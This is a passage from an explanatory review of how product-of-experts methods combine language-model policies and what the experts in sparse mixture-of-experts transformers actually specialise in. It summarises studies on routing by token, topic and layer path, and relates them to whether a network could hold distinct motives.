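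Later methods use the same arithmetic but get their experts from different sources. Hamidieh and colleagues describe two of these methods, MOD and DeRa. MOD multiplies models that were each trained on a single objective, and DeRa uses an aligned model and the same model before alignment to adjust the strength of alignment. Their own method, PoEM, uses a ratio like the one in DExperts for each expert, but with the shared starting model in place of the anti-expert. Each expert is therefore the change produced by training on one reward. Adding up learned value functions is different because it combines estimates of future reward rather than finished policies.

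PoEM fits the exponents by regression on a small sample of responses scored under the new reward, so nobody has to choose them by hand. On maths problems, where the experts had been trained for correct answers and for response length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of a directly trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert could be off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

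The fit can also fail, but checking beforehand how well the regression explains the new reward catches most failures. Hamidieh and colleagues held out one expert at a time and tried to predict it from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the held-out expert than the starting model was. Only 3 of 23 predictions failed when the regression had explained the new reward well, compared with 15 of 27 when it had not.

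### Experts that share a goal and motives that conflict

In the robot experiments, the experts all serve the same goal. Peng's eight experts were trained on one reward, Liu's four components on one set of demonstrations, and Cao's policies all on the same tasks. When such experts disagree, at least one is wrong, and combining them can cancel part of the error. Cao and colleagues prove that some weighted average of two noisy estimates of the same quantity is at least as accurate as the better estimate, and nearly always more accurate. The juice and safety motives aren't estimates of a common quantity, so the result doesn't apply to them.

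The finding that products can do several things at once carries over better. A child can hold a cup steady to avoid spilling the juice while stepping back from the stove to stay safe. A product lets each motive control the movements it has strong preferences about, as Peng's experts did with joints, whereas a mixture that draws one motive loses the other's contribution. This case is easy, though, because the two motives concern different parts of the body.

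The robot experiments provide little evidence about vetoes. Liu and colleagues suggest that each component could enforce a constraint, such as avoiding collisions, so that the product would satisfy all the constraints. But no component in the experiments was assigned a constraint, and the ones they describe handled lining up, approaching and grasping. The closest case to a veto was an image-based policy that worsened the performance of the policy it was combined with on the hammer task, but it did so because it was bad at the task.

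Experiments with language models come closer to real conflict. DExperts opposes two models, but the engineer chooses in advance, through α, which one prevails and by how much. PoEM includes a more balanced test. One of its experts was trained on helpfulness scores and another on harmlessness scores, and about half of their training prompts were harmful requests, where the two scores conflict. Hamidieh and colleagues combined the experts with three different weightings and compared each product with a model trained directly on the combined score. On a scale where 0 means identical to that model and 1 means no closer to it than the starting model, the product's typical distance was 0.58. For another group of experts, whose reward models largely agreed, it was 0.29.

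Multiplying still moved the model in the right direction when the rewards conflicted, but it predicted the trained compromise less well. The sample is small, with three weightings of one pair of experts on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the two groups differed in their prompts as well as in how far their rewards agreed. PoEM's exponents also don't vary with the prompt, so the product couldn't give harmlessness more weight on the harmful requests and helpfulness more weight on the rest.

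## What the experts in sparse transformers specialise in

Engineers decided how the experts in the robot policies and word-steering models above would combine. Many large language models also contain components called experts and a gate that chooses among them, but training determines what each expert does. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the top ten models with published designs on the comparison site Artificial Analysis are all of this kind. If each expert corresponded to something like one motive, the gate's choices would show which motive was in control at any moment.

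### Inside one layer

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it eventually converts into logits. Each layer adds to the residual stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward network. A sparse mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts.

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a typical design with 32 layers, eight experts per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer does the following for each token:

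1. The router, a single matrix, multiplies the token's residual stream x and produces one score per expert.
2. The router keeps the two highest scores and drops the other six.
3. Softmax turns the two scores into weights that sum to one. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The two chosen experts run, and each returns a list of 4,096 numbers.
5. The layer multiplies each list by its expert's weight, adds the two together and adds the result to x.

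In symbols, with T for the set of chosen experts, g_i for the weights and E_i(x) for an expert's output:

x_new = x + Σ_{i∈T} g_i(x) E_i(x)

The next layer has its own router and eight experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b instead runs 4 of 32 experts for each token, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Some models add shared experts that run for every token.

The main reason for the design is cost. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them on any one token.

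Left to itself, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty for uneven use. In the version that Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe, the penalty is

n Σ_i f_i P_i

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token goes to one of eight experts, the penalty is 1 when the router spreads its tokens and probabilities evenly, and 8 when it is certain about sending every token to the same expert.

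### The same name for a different model

A sparse layer looks like the gated mixture from 1991, but its router handles one token in one layer instead of a whole situation, and its experts don't produce distributions over actions. A 100-token reply from Mixtral involves at least 3,200 routing decisions, so no single decision sets the motive for the whole reply.

The layer adds the experts' internal vectors before the model computes any probabilities. A single expert has no policy of its own, because its output doesn't determine probabilities until later layers and the final map to logits have processed it. In the last layer, only that map remains, so the experts' outputs add as logits, which makes them factors in a product with the router's weights as exponents.

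An expert with a small weight can veto a word in a sparse transformer but not in a mixture of policies. Suppose the last layer gives two experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the second expert's output would lower a word's logit by 20 at full strength. At a weight of 0.27, ignoring the final rescaling, it lowers the logit by 5.4, which divides the word's odds by about 220. In a mixture of policies with the same weights, the word would keep at least 0.73 times the probability that the first expert gave it.

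The experts also learn differently. Let y be the combined output of the chosen experts and L the error in predicting the next token. The gradient for expert i's output is g_i ∂L/∂y, so the two chosen experts receive corrections in the same direction and only the sizes differ. Each learns to fix what the pair got wrong together, which is how experts behaved in the older systems that Jacobs and colleagues set out to improve. In Mixtral's design, the gradient for the router's score is

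∂L/∂z_i = g_i (E_i − y) · ∂L/∂y

Training lowers the error, so it raises an expert's score when that expert's output alone would have given a lower error than the blend. The six experts that did not run learn nothing from that token.

### Punctuation, articles and verbs

In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues made an early attempt to see what such experts do. Their model had an encoder, which reads a text with numbered markers in place of missing stretches, and a decoder, which fills in the gaps. Each had six sparse layers with 32 experts per layer. The researchers passed a batch of text through the model and looked at which experts the tokens went to.

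Some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, and others received mostly articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position. Zoph and colleagues say they picked these examples and that many other experts showed no clear pattern. They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder.

The entropy of the routing for the numbered markers, which is low when a few experts take them all, supports this. It ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 across the encoder's layers and was 3.4 in every decoder layer, close to the 3.5 that perfectly even routing over 32 experts would give. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the experts in use, which is between 3 and 9 in the encoder and about 30 in the decoder. These figures cover only the markers, and the evidence on verbs and names is a set of selected examples.

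Zoph and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the model balances its experts. The balancing penalty applies separately to each group of tokens. A group in the decoder had 456 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the encoder, and a larger share of them were markers, so the experts had less variety to divide up.

The same explanation fits a second model, trained on many languages. Its experts did not specialise by language, and one expert took both the English "for" and the French "pour". Each group contained only two to four passages, and so at most a few languages. To keep the load even within each group, every expert had to accept every language.

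### Topic or token

Jiang and colleagues, who developed Mixtral, expected that some of its experts might specialise in subjects such as biology or philosophy. To check, they counted how often the router chose each expert on different kinds of text, in the first, middle and last layers. The distribution was very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated maths problems had a slightly different distribution.

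The routing did follow patterns in grammar and position. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent a line of code, especially in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. By chance, two tokens in a row would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. The actual figure was about 14% in the first layer and between 24% and 28% in the middle layer, depending on the kind of text.

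Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found a stronger version of this in their own models, which have 32 experts per layer. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". The routing settled very early in training and stayed the same even after the developers cut the share of code in the training data and changed the training task. Xue and colleagues infer that once a token usually goes to one expert, sending it to another that has never processed it raises the error sharply, so the router goes back to the usual expert.

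One of their experts seemed to specialise in code and mathematics, but it actually preferred tokens common in both, such as the equals sign and the line break. Someone searching a network for motives could make the same mistake. An expert that is active whenever a model discusses danger might be responding to a few words common in such discussions.

The claim that context makes no difference to routing has not held up well. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral's developers probably made the experts by copying the feed-forward networks of a trained dense model, so the network already represented meaning when routing began.

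*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of sentences that share a word. In every model tested, the sets of experts that processed the word overlapped less when its meaning differed between the sentences, and the difference was larger in the intermediate layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) puts the word "apple" into an everyday text and a programming text. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two uses went to mostly the same experts, but in later layers they increasingly went to different ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think OpenMoE had not trained for long enough. Depth probably matters too, since the OpenMoE results come from the third sparse layer by default. However, Xue and colleagues report no significant differences between layers.

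A router that selects experts by context does not necessarily select them by subject. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, trained routers that send a whole passage to the same experts, so single words could not determine the choice. These routers still used similar experts for questions from different domains, such as global facts and management.

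### Narrow tasks that change with depth

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what experts do in current models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in small tasks instead of topics or single words.

Herbst and colleagues first compared the neurons inside experts with those in ordinary feed-forward networks. Using 12 models, they trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of code, from the activity of one or more neurons. One neuron was often enough in the sparse models, while the ordinary models usually needed several. The sparse models had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers took the best classifier from any expert in any layer. A model with 16 layers of 64 experts has 1,024 experts to choose from, while an ordinary model has only one feed-forward network per layer.

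They then labelled the experts automatically:

1. For each expert, they found the 20 passages where it had the largest effect on the residual stream, measured as its router weight times the length of its output vector.
2. A language model read these passages, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence description of its role.
3. A language model then read the description and 20 new passages, ten where the expert was active and ten where others were, and judged which ones fitted.

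They scored the judgments with F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the right passages and rarely accepts wrong ones. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8. The table gives some of the experts' labels.

| Model and layer | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Completes chemical and biological words after pieces such as "-amine" |
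| OLMoE, layer 4 | Continues patents and legal citations |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 14 | Completes rules terms from role-playing games |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Continues lists of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

Herbst and colleagues describe a loose progression through the layers. Early experts put word pieces together, middle ones handle grammar, deeper ones supply knowledge of a subject and late ones enforce formatting. For the late layers of OLMoE, they compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer, sorting the vocabulary into anywhere from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones. The experts differed from the average much more on the narrow groups, which they interpret as a sign of narrow tasks. Some of that gap would appear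 for any kind of expert, because merging narrow groups into broad ones tends to hide differences.

As a further check, they wrote sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at the second "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so this mainly shows that the router chose the right expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. Random selection would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time, so the 80% is meaningful only compared with the matched sentences, where the router chose the expert consistently.

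### A standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that do the same work in every subject. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each question, they recorded the probability that the router gave each expert, by default at the last token, and averaged the probabilities within each domain.

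To choose a layer's "standing committee", they took the experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of the domains and kept those with the best combination of high average rank and little variation between domains. The table shows the committee's size and its share of the router's total weight in three layers of each model.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (64 experts) | 4 experts, 66.3% | 3 experts, 60.7% | 4 experts, 70.5% |
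| OLMoE-1B-7B (64 experts) | 3 experts, 43.9% | 2 experts, 29.7% | 3 experts, 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (128 experts) | 4 experts, 54.0% | 5 experts, 67.0% | 3 experts, 50.9% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts that run for every token. Its designers added them to take over common knowledge and leave the other experts free to specialise, but a committee still formed among the others.

The domains also used largely the same experts overall. Wang, Xu and colleagues divided the number of top experts two domains share by the number that are top experts in at least one of them. The average was 0.87 in all three models. With eight top experts per domain, two domains that shared seven would score 0.78, and two that shared all eight would score 1.

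Committee members responded to question marks, words such as "which" and "suppose", and common words such as "the" and "in". Technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context. Switching off the committee in any one of three example layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the model's share of correct answers from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 0.03 to between 0.36 and 0.38. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with switching off other experts, so the damage could partly come from disrupting any busy part of the layer.

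The method probably overstates how much the domains share. The measurements were usually taken at the last token, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in the same format whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show how misleading such measurements can be in a different model, gpt-oss-20b. In its later layers, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon went to almost identical experts while the model was reading them. Once it began answering the question, the two patterns diverged. Cutting the last two layers to 12 of their 32 experts barely affected the model's predictions on prompts but made its predictions of the answers much worse.

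Committee membership also depends on how many experts run. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced the number in OLMoE from eight to six, 39% of the original members remained on the committee, and with four, 17% did.

The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. An expert that handles "and" and "or" has a narrow task but is active in every subject, because every subject uses those words. Both studies examined OLMoE and Qwen3, but Herbst and colleagues labelled experts by the moments when they had the most effect, while Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged the router's preferences over many questions. The remaining disagreement is about how much of an expert's work the narrow label describes.

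### Several unrelated jobs per expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied what the experts in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b specialise in. They used sparse autoencoders to break each model's residual stream into many features that are easier to interpret. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted short descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

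An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it covered a single coherent subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were a random selection. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, each in the deepest layer tested. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance but cover many unrelated things. One expert was active for both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices.

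Lasy and colleagues also tested Herbst's labelling method under stricter conditions. The expert was active in only 15% of the passages, which is close to how often the router chooses an expert, and the judge had to find a real match in context. The table gives average F1 scores across layers.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "active" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Look up the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
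| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Lasy and colleagues' labels, built from many features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, as in the original test, answering "active" every time already scores 0.67, so the scores above 0.8 are less impressive than they look. A label based on an expert's strongest activations describes one of its functions and misses the others. Even the best labels in the table leave much of the routing unexplained, and they depend on how well the autoencoder breaks up the residual stream.

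Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why unrelated jobs end up in the same expert. Topics that rarely occur together, such as C code and cooking, can share an expert without interfering with each other. The balancing penalty also encourages the router to split up single topics. When the penalty is applied to a small batch, most of the text may concern a few subjects, which the router has to spread over all the experts. Zoph and colleagues gave the same explanation for the experts that handled every language.

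Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a more general explanation. Because the router is a single matrix, tokens with similar residual streams get similar scores, so experts divide the text according to how the network already represents it. The balancing penalty trains the router to suppress whatever the tokens have in common. The divisions can be surprising. When different models solved the same maths problem, their written solutions shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as between one model's solutions to two different problems.

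### Paths through the layers

A single expert may be too small a unit of analysis. Ye and colleagues followed each token through several layers and recorded the top-scoring expert in each. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took different paths depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

They then collected about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish and grouped those that took exactly the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. The groups were coherent. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald's.

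This is partly because each router responds to only part of the residual stream. Ye and colleagues separated that part exactly from the rest and found that it predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The remainder, which cannot affect the current choice, predicted the next layer's top expert at least about 65% of the time. Each layer therefore sorts tokens by a different property, and combining the rough sortings from several layers gives a precise one.

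The number of possible paths makes their coherence less surprising, though. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, and two tokens share one only if the router in every layer sends both to the same expert. Any sufficiently detailed way of sorting tokens would produce tight groups. The result shows that the routing contains information about meaning, but not that a path has a single function or that the network would lose one ability without it.

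### Experts that follow topics by design

Experts can specialise by topic if the designer assigns them to topics. In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. Every feed-forward layer had one expert for each kind. The models had no learned router and used each document's label to choose the expert, so every token in a court opinion went to the legal expert.

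The main benefit was that the developers could add an expert for a new kind of text without disturbing the others, or remove one to make the model behave roughly as if it had never seen that kind. When a document's type was unknown, the model estimated it from the text and combined the experts with weights to match. This design is much closer to a gated mixture of policies than Mixtral is, because each expert forms a complete language model together with the attention layers that all eight share.

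The gain in prediction was modest for large models. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. With 125 million parameters per processor, the version that weights its experts reached a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary model. With 1.3 billion, the scores were 13.4 and 13.8. An ordinary model of that size also reached 13.4 when each passage began with a label for its kind of text, so it could adapt to the context just as well without separate experts for each kind of text.

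Wang, Bhagia and Min obtained similar groupings without labels. Their model, EMO, gives each document a limited pool of experts, which varies in size at random between 8 and 127, and routes every token in the document to eight experts from that pool. They trained EMO and a standard sparse model on a trillion tokens each, and the two performed about equally well on most tests.

The difference appeared when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to a subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on subject exams, while the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth, EMO lost 3 points and the standard model 15. EMO's groups of experts corresponded to subjects such as mathematics and code, while the standard model's experts specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation.

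When Wang, Bhagia and Min applied the balancing penalty to a few documents at a time, it pushed each document's tokens apart while the pool held them together, and training became unstable. Balancing over many documents at once solved the problem. The experiment supports the idea that ordinary models lack subject experts partly because of how developers train the router, and not because of a limit on what a router can do. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) also supports this idea by constructing, on paper, a one-layer network in which the router recognises the form of a question and sends it to an expert for that task.

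### One motive, many experts

These findings make it unlikely that a learned expert corresponds to one motive. Nowlan and Hinton's experts split up the vowels or the speakers depending on their gate's input, and a transformer's router receives a residual stream that encodes grammar, word identity and much else. The router is trained to reduce prediction errors and keep the load even across experts, and neither objective favours divisions that a person would name. Law and medicine are obvious ways to divide up text, yet they rarely get experts of their own, so there is little reason to expect an expert for caution or ambition.

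Routing also differs from activation in shard theory, where any number of shards can be active at once. A router with a budget of eight runs eight experts for every token, regardless of how much processing the token needs, so it can select one expert only by leaving out another.

A sparse transformer could still have distinct motives, because a motive could be spread over many experts, layers and attention heads. Suppose the safety motive in the kitchen is the sum of equal logit contributions from 20 experts. Removing one expert weakens the motive's logits by 5% and raises the chance of reaching for the hot stove only from 0.09 to 0.10. Removing ten raises it to 0.32. A researcher who tested the experts one at a time would probably miss a motive that strongly affects the child's behaviour.

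Some research links small sets of experts to whether a model refuses unsafe requests. But as Lasy and colleagues point out about such results, an expert that takes part in a behaviour may do many other things too. The same holds for any expert that seems to match a motive.

The studies of routing compare words, languages and subjects, not situations in which a model has reasons both for and against an action, so they are better evidence of how networks organise text than of how they settle conflicts. They do show that which parts of the network are used depends on context, as with the different paths of the colon, and this is one thing shard theory needs. EMO also suggests that a developer could encourage separate groups of experts for separate goals, perhaps by restricting the pool of experts according to the goal instead of the document. But if two such groups were active for the same token,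 the network would still add their outputs in the residual stream, so their effects would combine more like a product than like a mixture.
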